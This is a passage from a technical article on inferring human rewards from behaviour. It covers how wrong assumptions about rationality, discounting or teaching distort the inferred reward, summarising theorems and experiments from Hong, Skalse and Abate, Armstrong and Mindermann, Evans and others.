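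In the last row, the learner can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a person knows only two routes, both long and both through lava, and takes the slightly less bad one. The learner's set of possible routes leaves out the worse one but includes several that are shorter and cross less lava. The person's choice is the worst route in that set, so the learner infers that they prefer lava and long routes.

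The median regret was 0 for every kind of mistake, so most errors about the options did not change what the learner did. The mean of 2.06 comes from a few large regrets, the largest of which was 24.7. With 24 trials, that mean could easily have been quite different.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the learner should assume the person considered too many options rather than too few, which makes the outcome in the last row less likely. That seems right for option sets drawn at random, but their realistic examples count against it. The peanut learner went wrong by assuming too many options. So did a learner on a fifth grid, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume that a goal is where a route ends. The learner assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and its regret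 was 0.67.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A robot can learn faster from a teacher if it expects to be taught. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when that expectation is wrong. They call people who simply pursue the reward literal and people who try to teach it pedagogic, and they label each robot by the kind of person it expects.

In their example, a robot wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always fine. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks grass or pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass to make the point. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the two rules are equally likely and the robot sees one walk. Its average log loss is then:

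| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher** | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Literal person** | 0.48 | no upper limit |

A literal robot that sees someone on the pavement assigns a probability of two thirds to grass being forbidden. If the person was teaching, that conclusion is right but too weak. A pedagogic robot is certain that grass is forbidden, which may be wrong if the person was literal and happened to take the pavement.

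Milli and Dragan prove that the order of the four cells holds for any task, provided that teaching doesn't make the literal robot do worse. A pedagogic robot responds to a teacher as well as any robot can, so it does at least as well with a teacher as a literal robot does. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teacher tries to help it. And a literal robot responds to a literal person as well as any robot can, so it does at least as well with that person as a pedagogic robot does. Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

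They then tested the four combinations on people's moves from the experiment with coloured tiles, in which Ho and colleagues asked some participants to teach and others only to score points. There were eight possible rewards. As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic robot watching people who were only playing did significantly worse than a literal robot watching people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both watched the teachers, although that difference was not statistically significant.

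That result needs explaining, because the pedagogic model predicted people's behaviour relatively well. Milli and Dragan hypothesise that people differ in how much they teach, and that this variation reduces the pedagogic robot's accuracy more. They found some support for this, but letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was improved its predictions of behaviour without improving its inferences about the reward. A more accurate model of behaviour can even make the inferred reward less accurate. Errors in predicting common moves may do no harm if those moves are equally common under every reward, while a small error about a rare and revealing move can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

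### Raters who compare answers

The largest use of reward inference from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements, usually with the Boltzmann formula and one fixed β, and then train the chatbot to earn a high reward.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists risk aversion and myopia among the biases likely to affect human raters' judgements. It also says that tired or careless raters may fall back on the rule that longer answers are better. A reward model that treats their choices as true preferences plus random error will learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained with it will learn to be long-winded.

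Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested what a fixed β does when most labels are biased. They used two sets of questions designed to trigger well-known errors, one with 205 questions and the other with 30,000 test cases, from which they excluded those about stereotypes. In a classic example of such a question, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and by default the simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

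A reward model with a single β can't correct for this bias. It fits the 75 per cent by giving the biased answer a reward higher by ln 3 / β, or 1.10 when β = 1. Lowering β, the cautious choice in the earlier tests, widens that gap, and no positive value reverses it. Because the errors all favour the biased answer, more labels increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

Horter and colleagues instead gave each comparison its own β. A language model estimated the probability D that bias had influenced the label, and the comparison then received

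β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. For a single question with three biased labels to every correct one, the formula implies that the reward model will favour the correct answer if the biased labels get less than a third of the β of the correct ones.

Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained without the adjustment, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The method still worked when a large share of the labels was biased.

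The improvement relies on the language model recognising biased answers. On the larger set of questions, it sometimes classified biased answers as unbiased and unbiased ones as biased, and the researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each bias. This correction is feasible for errors with an agreed right answer, like the one about Linda, but would be harder where the question is what the rater wants. The method also discounts biased labels without interpreting them, so it can limit the damage from a bias but can't extract the extra information that Chan and colleagues found in biased behaviour.

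A rater's biases may also change from hour to hour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that RLHF assumes disagreement between raters is noise around one fixed preference, although some of it may come from shifts in the raters' state. Developers often have timestamps for the labels, but they seldom have a direct measure of the raters' state or of what the raters had seen before, so they have little data for testing this assumption.

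## How accurate the human model must be

No model of a person will be perfect. In the lunch problem, a learner that assumed a slightly wrong discount factor did better than if it had watched a rational person, but one that assumed a badly wrong discount factor did worse than if it had watched nobody. Whether reward inference can work in practice therefore depends on how fast the error in the reward grows with the error in the human model. Better psychology would make learners steadily more reliable if a mostly accurate model always led to a mostly accurate reward. But Skalse and Abate warn that misspecification may be "practically insurmountable" if slight errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward.

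Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem in support of each possibility. They measure the error in the human model by relative entropy, usually called the KL divergence. It is the average, over the actions the person takes, of

ln (the person's probability of the action / the model's probability of it),

and it is zero only when the two policies agree. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

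For example, suppose a person chooses between an action with reward θ and one with reward 0, where θ = 3 and β = 1. The human model predicts that they will take the zero-reward action 4.7 per cent of the time. If the real person also loses concentration once in every fifty choices and then picks at random, they take it 5.6 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.0009. After unlimited observation, a learner whose model omits the lapses infers θ = 2.82, a squared error of 0.03.

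### A close model and a distant reward

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, such as how far to press a pedal, a nearly correct human model can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any human model, dataset and divergence above zero, there is a demonstrator who stays within that divergence of the model in every state and under every reward, and for whom each action in the dataset is the most likely one. The learner's squared error about this demonstrator's reward is more than half the maximum possible.

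They construct the demonstrator like this:

1. Let the learner infer a reward from the dataset, using its own model.
2. Choose a true reward far from the inferred one.
3. Under every other reward, let the demonstrator behave exactly as the model predicts. Under the true reward, add a narrow spike of extra probability around each action in the dataset.
4. Narrow the spikes until the divergence is as small as required.

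A learner whose human model included the spikes would identify the true reward, because no other reward makes those actions so likely. Those actions are not unusual under the actual learner's model, so the learner keeps its first answer.

In their illustration, the person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more when θ is close to 1, and low numbers earn more when θ is close to 0. The learner sees a single choice near 1 and infers that θ is near 1. θ is actually near 0, but the person is a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around that choice than the model predicts. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks a number inside it less than once in a thousand choices, and the divergence is only about 0.01.

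Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because it puts the bias exactly where the data happen to be. It also needs a very unusual dataset. Each action is the most likely one in that it sits on a spike, the highest point of the distribution, but the spikes are so narrow that the person hardly ever acts inside them. If the spikes together hold a thousandth of the probability, ten independent choices will all land in them about once in 10³⁰ datasets. A real person who liked pressing a pedal to a certain depth would also presumably like nearly the same depth almost as much.

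### A limit on the error

The positive theorem assumes that the human model is strongly log-concave in θ. This means that for every action in every state, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the action curves downwards as a function of θ. Its second derivative must never be above −c, for some fixed c > 0.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average of −ln π̃(a | s; θ) over the person's actions, where π̃ is the policy the human model predicts. The true parameter is θ*, and the learner chooses the θ̃ that minimizes L.

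- L bends upwards by at least c everywhere and has its minimum at θ̃. Moving from θ̃ to θ* must therefore raise it by at least (c/2) × (θ̃ − θ*)².
- No model predicts the person's actions better on average than the person's actual probabilities do. If H is the average those probabilities would achieve, L can't fall below H anywhere, so L(θ*) − L(θ̃) is at most L(θ*) − H.
- L(θ*) − H is the divergence D between the person's policy and the model's policy under the true reward.

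Putting these together gives

(θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Hong and colleagues state the theorem for finite datasets and average the error over the datasets the person might produce. They also require the person's real policy to be log-concave, which rules out the spikes. In the version with unlimited data, only the human model has to be log-concave. The limit then covers even the person with spikes, because someone who watches them for long enough will see mostly ordinary choices.

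The divergence in this theorem is an average over the states the person visits, computed only for the true reward. A model can therefore be badly wrong about situations the person never encounters, or about how they would behave if they wanted something else, without weakening the guarantee.

### What c depends on

For the choice between θ and 0 with β = 1, the curve bends by p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the paying action. This is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. If θ can be as high as 4, p can reach 0.98, so c is 0.0177 and 2/c is about 113. The theorem then gives these limits for the person who loses concentration once in fifty choices:

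| True θ | Inferred θ | Actual error | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The same lapses do about twenty times as much harm at θ = 4 as at θ = 1. Under the model, a person with θ = 4 picks the worthless action in only 1.8 per cent of choices, and the lapses add almost one percentage point. The learner therefore estimates θ from a rate that is about 50 per cent too high.

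The constant c measures how sharply the human model tells neighbouring rewards apart. With other values of β, the curve bends by β² × p × (1 − p), which gives these multipliers when θ can be as high as 4:

| β | 2/c |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 832 |
| 0.6 | 73 |
| 1 | 113 |
| 2 | 1,490 |
| 10 | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |

The guarantee is strongest at about β = 0.6, weak for a person who chooses almost at random, and practically worthless for one who is nearly rational. At β = 10, someone with θ = 4 makes mistakes so rarely that a single unmodelled mistake would outweigh all the learner's other data. So the moderate noise that makes behaviour informative also makes the learner less sensitive to errors in its model.

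The multiplier also shows how accurate a model must be for a given purpose. Suppose θ is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the learner picks the value nearest to its estimate. This choice is correct if the estimate's error is below 0.5, which the theorem guarantees when the divergence is below 0.25 / 113 = 0.0022. At θ = 4, the model predicts that the person takes the worthless action 1.8 per cent of the time. The divergence stays below the threshold only if the true rate is no more than 2.7 per cent, and few models of human behaviour are accurate to within one percentage point.

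If θ could be any number, c would be zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The designer has to know in advance roughly how large the rewards can be.

The condition can also fail because a task has more than one step. Hong and colleagues explain that, for the condition to hold, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises must not become more attractive again as θ rises further. This can't happen in the one-step example, because the value of each action is a straight line in θ. In longer tasks, changing θ can also change which later actions are best. In their example of a grid of nine squares, going up from the centre is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A nearly optimal person on this grid breaks the condition without being adversarial.

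### A wrong discount factor

Hong and colleagues also work out how large the divergence can get when the learner has the wrong discount factor. If the person uses γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, with k actions and no reward larger than R in size, the divergence is at most

2kR × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

Suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the person uses 0.9. The formula limits the divergence to 4 × 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 360. This limit is useless because the divergence can't exceed about 200 however the person behaves. At a discount factor of 0.99, the values of two actions can differ by at most 200, so the model never gives an action a probability much below exp(−200). The limit on the squared error in the reward would be 360 × 2/c.

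The formula for a person who misjudges the odds has the same weakness. At a discount factor of 0.99, it gives 200 even if the person only mistakes an 80 per cent chance for 80.25 per cent.

Both formulas are more useful when planning is short-sighted. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.4, the limit is 1.3, well below the largest possible divergence of about 4. For far-sighted tasks, the formulas do not show whether the real divergence is large or small, so a researcher would have to measure it directly.

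### Landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues tested how the reward error grows in practice. Their simulated people crossed one of three small grids towards a goal worth 3 per step once they reached it. They could instead settle for a waypoint worth 1 per step, and they had to avoid lava, where they would be stuck with 0. They moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. The learner assumed they were Boltzmann-rational and chose the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

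On all three grids, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence was also a better predictor of the reward error than the size of the bias was. Misjudging the odds affected the inferred reward much more on one grid than on the other two, but it also affected behaviour more on that grid.

The test gave similar results in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly.

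To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was not in the middle. The learner began with a nearly optimal pilot as its human model. As the researchers mixed in more of the imitation policy, the error in the inferred pad position fell.

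This is encouraging, but mixing in the right answer moves the model straight towards the truth in every state at once, which research on human behaviour seldom does. Suppose a person with θ = 3 has a β of 1.2 and loses concentration once in fifty choices, while the learner assumes β = 1 and no lapses. The learner infers θ = 3.29, because its two mistakes partly cancel. If a psychologist then tells the learner about the lapses but not about β, its model describes the person's attention better but predicts their choices less well. It now infers 3.60, which doubles the error.

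Each of these experiments also had a single unknown number with a narrow range. That made the reward easy to identify, which matters a great deal.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate reach a gloomier conclusion by asking what a learner can guarantee if the reward could be anything. As before, f is the learner's human model and g is the person's real planner. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call f robust to g under these conditions:

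- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner always ends up with a reward equivalent to the true one.
- The same would be true if the person really did follow f.
- The model f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- The functions f and g are different.

Two rewards can be judged equivalent by a looser or a stricter standard. The looser standard requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

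| The learner assumes | Looser standard: robust to | Stricter standard: robust to |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rationality | anyone who sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | Boltzmann-rational people with any β |
| Perfect rationality | nobody | nobody |

The person who loses concentration belongs in the upper left cell. The learner estimates θ incorrectly, but the person still takes the best action most often, so the inferred reward has the right optimal policy. This is a substantial advantage of the Boltzmann model over perfect rationality, as long as the environment stays the same.

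### The wrong β

No amount of behavioural data can separate β from the scale of the rewards, so a learner with unlimited data and a wrong β gets only the scale wrong, and its decisions don't change. This is consistent with the simulations in which overestimating β did serious harm, because those learners had little data or could not rescale the reward.

Assumptions about the reward can turn this harmless error into a harmful one. In the lunch problem, suppose the sandwich is worth 1 and the meal 3, so that crossing the bridge is worth 1.7 more than going to the kiosk. The person has β = 1, but the learner assumes β = 4 and infers a difference of only 0.425. If both rewards are unknown, the learner can infer 0.25 for the sandwich and 0.75 for the meal, which are in the correct proportion. If it assumes that the sandwich is worth 1, it infers that the meal is worth 1.58 instead of 3.

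Both learners would cross the bridge when it is open. If the warden starts turning back half the walkers, the true value of trying to cross is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35, which is still more than the sandwich is worth. The learner with the right proportions still tries to cross. The other learner correctly assumed that the sandwich is worth 1, but it values the bridge at only 0.71 and so goes to the kiosk.

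### The wrong discount factor or transitions

Skalse and Abate found in 2023 that no standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function, even by the looser standard, unless the person's actions don't affect what happens next. They expected that a discount factor close to the right one would still lead to a similar ranking of policies, but they later showed that it may not.

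*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards. To compute it, the paper removes potential shaping and any shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes, scales what is left to length 1, and halves the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is small, someone who optimizes one reward is guaranteed to lose little as measured by the other.

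The squared distance that Hong and colleagues use to compare rewards does not reliably reflect whether those rewards lead to similar decisions. A reward is far from a hundred times itself, although both lead to the same decisions, and a tiny reward is close to its negative, which leads to opposite decisions.

A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that a model with the wrong discount factor is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close that factor is to the correct one. The only exception is again when actions don't affect what happens next.

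The cause is potential shaping, which depends on the discount factor. Suppose a person discounts by 0.9 and values the sandwich at 1. Here are two possible reasons for their behaviour:

| | Reward for crossing | Reward for the meal | Bridge minus kiosk at 0.9 | Bridge minus kiosk at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the meal | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Hates crossing, loves the meal | −90 | 102 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

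At a discount factor of 0.9, the two people behave identically. A learner that assumes 0.89 might conclude that the person is indifferent to crossing and values the meal at 2.02. This conclusion is almost perfect if the first row describes the person. If the second row does, the learner's reward favours the bridge at a discount factor of 0.89, but the person's real reward favours the kiosk.

A wrong transition function causes a similar confusion. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, someone on a slippery grid who tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any step right and −1 for any step left, while another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the opposite amounts for steps left. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, so the person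 behaves the same way under either. On firm ground, going right is better under the first reward and going left is better under the second. A learner that wrongly thinks the person expects firm ground will therefore infer something like the first reward, even if the second is the true one.

They also prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann one, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. Someone with β = 1 who crosses the bridge 50.25 per cent of the time values it 0.01 more than the kiosk. If the learner's model is off by half a percentage point, it may infer that they value the bridge 0.01 less, which reverses the ranking and gives a distance of 1. This error does little harm, because the person is almost indifferent and the wrong choice loses them only 0.01 in reward.

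### Why the results disagree

Both sets of theorems are correct. They differ in what they assume about the reward and in what they count as an error:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | parameters within a limited range, which the data can identify | any reward function, unless the designer restricts them |
| Human model | log probabilities bend by at least c | any model with the usual ambiguities |
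| Error in the reward | squared distance between parameters | difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Guarantee | average error for the true reward | largest error for any reward |

Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best-fitting reward is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether strong log-concavity is common. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limits and treat identifiability as a separate question. In the bridge example, however, a small error in the discount factor does great harm only because a second reward fits the same behaviour, so the two questions are connected.

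The harm from a wrong discount factor depends on how extreme the second reward is. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, reversing a preference of about 0.8 takes hidden rewards of nearly 80 or more. If no single reward can exceed 10 in size, a discount error of 0.01 shifts the comparison by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse that preference. With a larger error, ordinary rewards are enough. If the learner assumes 0.6, the same reversal happens for a person who gets −0.9 from crossing and 3 from the meal. So an approximately correct discount factor may be good enough if the designer can rule out extreme rewards, but a badly wrong one is dangerous either way.

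Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions can remove their counterexamples. For instance, if only one step in the task carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer matters, but only because the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. It is hard to make sure that the restricted set still includes the true reward.

Economists often restrict rewards by fixing the reward of one action in each state, such as doing nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a 2025 paper, extends this to fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state, and proves that either restriction leaves exactly one reward that fits. The paper also shows that a good fit is no evidence that the human model is right, because setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability lets the model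 reproduce any behaviour in which every action sometimes occurs. If the person doesn't follow the model, the learner still gets a unique reward, but it may not be the person's actual reward.

The negative theorems also overstate the danger for a learner that stays in one environment, because they compare the inferred reward with the true one at a single discount factor. A learner that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.89 and also plans with it will cross the bridge, which is what a person who discounts by 0.9 wants in both rows of the example. More generally, a Boltzmann learner with unlimited data that plans with the same wrong factor it assumed will choose the action the person takes most often. The errors in inference and planning stop cancelling when the environment changes, or when the person's short-sightedness is an error the learner should correct.

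Skalse and Abate's theorems show that a learner with a wrong model of the human can't rule out a bad error in the reward it infers. They don't show how often such errors occur, and Skalse and Abate suggest studying rewards drawn from a realistic distribution. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore overstates the theory when it says that a wrong model almost always produces a wrong reward.

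A designer who can't narrow the rewards down to one could still calculate how much a wrong choice might lose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action whose worst loss, over all the rewards that fit the data, is smallest. If a learner must choose at a discount factor of 0.89 and both rows of the example are possible, crossing could lose 0.22 and going to the kiosk could lose 0.78, so it should cross. The smallest worst loss, here 0.22, shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose. But the set of rewards must include the true one, and a wrong human model can leave it out.

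### Errors that more data cannot remove

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a guarantee under assumptions between these extremes. Their learner watches the same person in several environments with different transitions and chooses which environment to use next. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded weights. Most of the paper assumes that the learner knows β, but an appendix covers people who don't match the model.

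The appendix assumes that the person acts as if their reward were slightly different from their true one. This covers a person who is a little mistaken about the goal of the task. It also covers a person whose β differs from the value the learner assumes, because they behave as if all the weights were multiplied by the ratio of the two values. In this setting, a wrong β only rescales the reward, provided the rescaled weights stay within the limit.

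Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's loss has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other remains however many demonstrations the learner sees, and is proportional to how much the person's behaviour falls short of the best behaviour for their true reward. If the person is mistaken about the goal, the learner ends up with the same mistake.

Even a wrong β causes some of this permanent loss, although the rescaled reward still ranks policies correctly by the rewards they earn. The paper's measure of loss includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, so a policy with the wrong amount of randomness scores lower than the best one. The limit on this loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is 25 times as high when β is 50 per cent higher than the learner assumes as when it is 10 per cent higher.

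The guarantee covers only people whose behaviour in every environment can be explained by the same slightly wrong reward. It generally doesn't cover short-sighted people, because the reward that would make their behaviour look far-sighted depends on how long they have to wait, which changes from one environment to the next. Villin and colleagues' experiments don't test the guarantee, because all their simulated experts have the β that the learner assumes.

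## Finding out which bias a person has

In most of the simulations so far, the experimenters chose the demonstrator's planner and could give it to the learner. Nobody can do that for a real person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't identify a person's planner from behaviour alone, however much behaviour it observes.

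### Opposite wants, identical behaviour

In the lunch problem, if the sandwich is worth 1 and the meal across the bridge is worth 2, a rational person values the kiosk at 1 and the bridge at 1.8, so they cross. A perverse person always takes the action that is worst for them. If they dislike both meals, valuing the sandwich at −1 and the meal across the bridge at −2, then the kiosk is worth −1 and the bridge −1.8, so they cross too.

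Watching the rational person and the perverse one in another environment doesn't help tell them apart. When the warden turns back half the walkers, the bridge is worth 0.9 to the rational person and −0.9 to the perverse one, and both go to the kiosk. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the ranking of the actions, so the perverse person's worst action is the rational person's best. Noise in their choices doesn't help either, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on β × Q. A person with β = 1 therefore crosses as often as one with β = −1 and the opposite rewards.

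A learner should cross the open bridge if it is acting for the rational person, and go to the kiosk if it is acting for the perverse person.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because for any policy there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward. Someone with this planner crosses the bridge out of habit, so their crossing is compatible with any taste in food. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a learner without further assumptions does, there is a reward that fits the person's behaviour and under which the learner's loss is at least half the largest possible for any policy under any reward.

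### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse explanation, even though few people would take it seriously. An explanation here is a planner together with a reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure its simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the sensible explanation into the perverse one takes two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, so their shortest programs are about equally long.

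Some other absurd explanations are at least as short as any sensible one could be, give or take a few lines of code:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The person thinks only about the next reward, and gets 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.
- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and tries to get as little reward as possible.

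Each of these programs is a description of the person's policy plus a few lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it contains information that the policy does not: which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. They give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of product, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds when someone argues with them.

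This last part is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. It could be wrong, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might itself work by representing what they want and then planning for it. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones, including the perverse one, so length still wouldn't single it out.

The proofs also depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which a single character stands for the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that operations such as changing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

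People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. A learner would need some of these assumptions too.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he has the winning hand. An observer who could see her calculation could tell which, but only if they already knew which parts of it referred to the cards and which to Bob's manner.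 The response times that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use are a modest form of such evidence, and interpreting them also requires an assumption about how people decide.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

A learner can assume that the person's planner belongs to a known family and infer which member it is, along with the reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who may discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs. The learner jointly infers the person's rewards and beliefs, how noisy their choices are, how steeply they discount, and whether they are naïve or sophisticated about their own future choices. It applies Bayes' rule to a grid of possible combinations.

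In their main example, a doughnut shop has two identical branches. One is close to where Alice starts, and the other is slightly further away, on the shortest route to a vegetarian café. Alice sets off along that route, reaches the second branch and goes in. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

An example with invented numbers shows how hyperbolic discounting explains Alice's route. Suppose a doughnut gives a reward of 6 on arrival, and the café gives a reward of X one step after arrival, when the benefits of a healthier meal appear. The branches are 4 and 5 steps away, and the café is 7 steps away. Alice divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t.

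- At the start, the nearer doughnut is worth 6/5 = 1.2 to her and the café X/9. She sets off for the café if X is above 10.8.
- At the door of the second branch, a doughnut is worth 6 and the café X/4. She goes in if X is below 24.

If Alice is naïve, her route shows that X is between 10.8 and 24. The café is worth more to her than the doughnut she ate. No exponential discounter would take this route without noise or a false belief.

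Beth takes a longer, 9-step route to the café that avoids the second branch. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would give in at the door if X is below 24. At the start, the café is worth X/11 to her by the long route, which is more than 1.2 if X is above 13.2. Her detour therefore implies that X is between 13.2 and 24, because with a higher X she would trust herself to walk past the doughnuts.

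Both routes have other possible explanations. Alice may not have known about the nearer branch, and Beth may have set out for a noodle shop on the way and found it closed. The learner gives each such possibility a probability.

Evans and colleagues then showed the learner three lunch choices by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The learner put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59 per cent. A learner that did not model hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

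### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same routes. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations for Alice's route or Beth's. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

Other participants saw just one route, with no earlier lunches, and explained it in their own words (31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's). The learner and the participants agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation for each route. Both rated temptation less likely than false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking one branch of the doughnut shop more than the other. Temptation explains these routes only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, so without other evidence the learner gives temptation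 a low probability.

Another 50 participants saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent of them concluded that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95 per cent margin of error of 7 percentage points, but that is one standard error for 50 people, and the margin should be about 14. The result is therefore compatible with both the learner's 59 per cent and an even split. It does count against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one, since almost everyone would then have answered doughnuts.

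Agreement with human judges suggests that the learner's assumptions resemble the ones people use. That is useful if a learner needs the normative assumptions people share. But agreement can't show that the inferences are correct, because people can share a mistake, and Alice and Beth are only paths drawn on a map, with no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such learners.

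The method also depends on the true bias being in the family. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A learner that models hyperbolic discounting but not this mistake might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

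### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could work without being given a list of biases. Their learner models the person's planning with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The network contains an approximate version of value iteration, with adjustable parts that can imitate a biased person's calculations. To fit the person's behaviour, the learner can adjust the network when the rewards are known, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

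Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the learner still needs assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that the person plans in the same way in all similar tasks, and they add one of two further assumptions. Algorithm 1 assumes that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks:

1. Train the network on those tasks until it reproduces the person's behaviour.
2. Keep the network fixed, and in every other task look for the reward that makes it reproduce the behaviour there.

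Algorithm 2 knows none of the rewards and assumes that the person is close to rational:

1. Simulate a rational agent in random tasks and train the network to imitate it.
2. Keep the network fixed and find the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour.
3. Starting from there, adjust the network and the rewards together.

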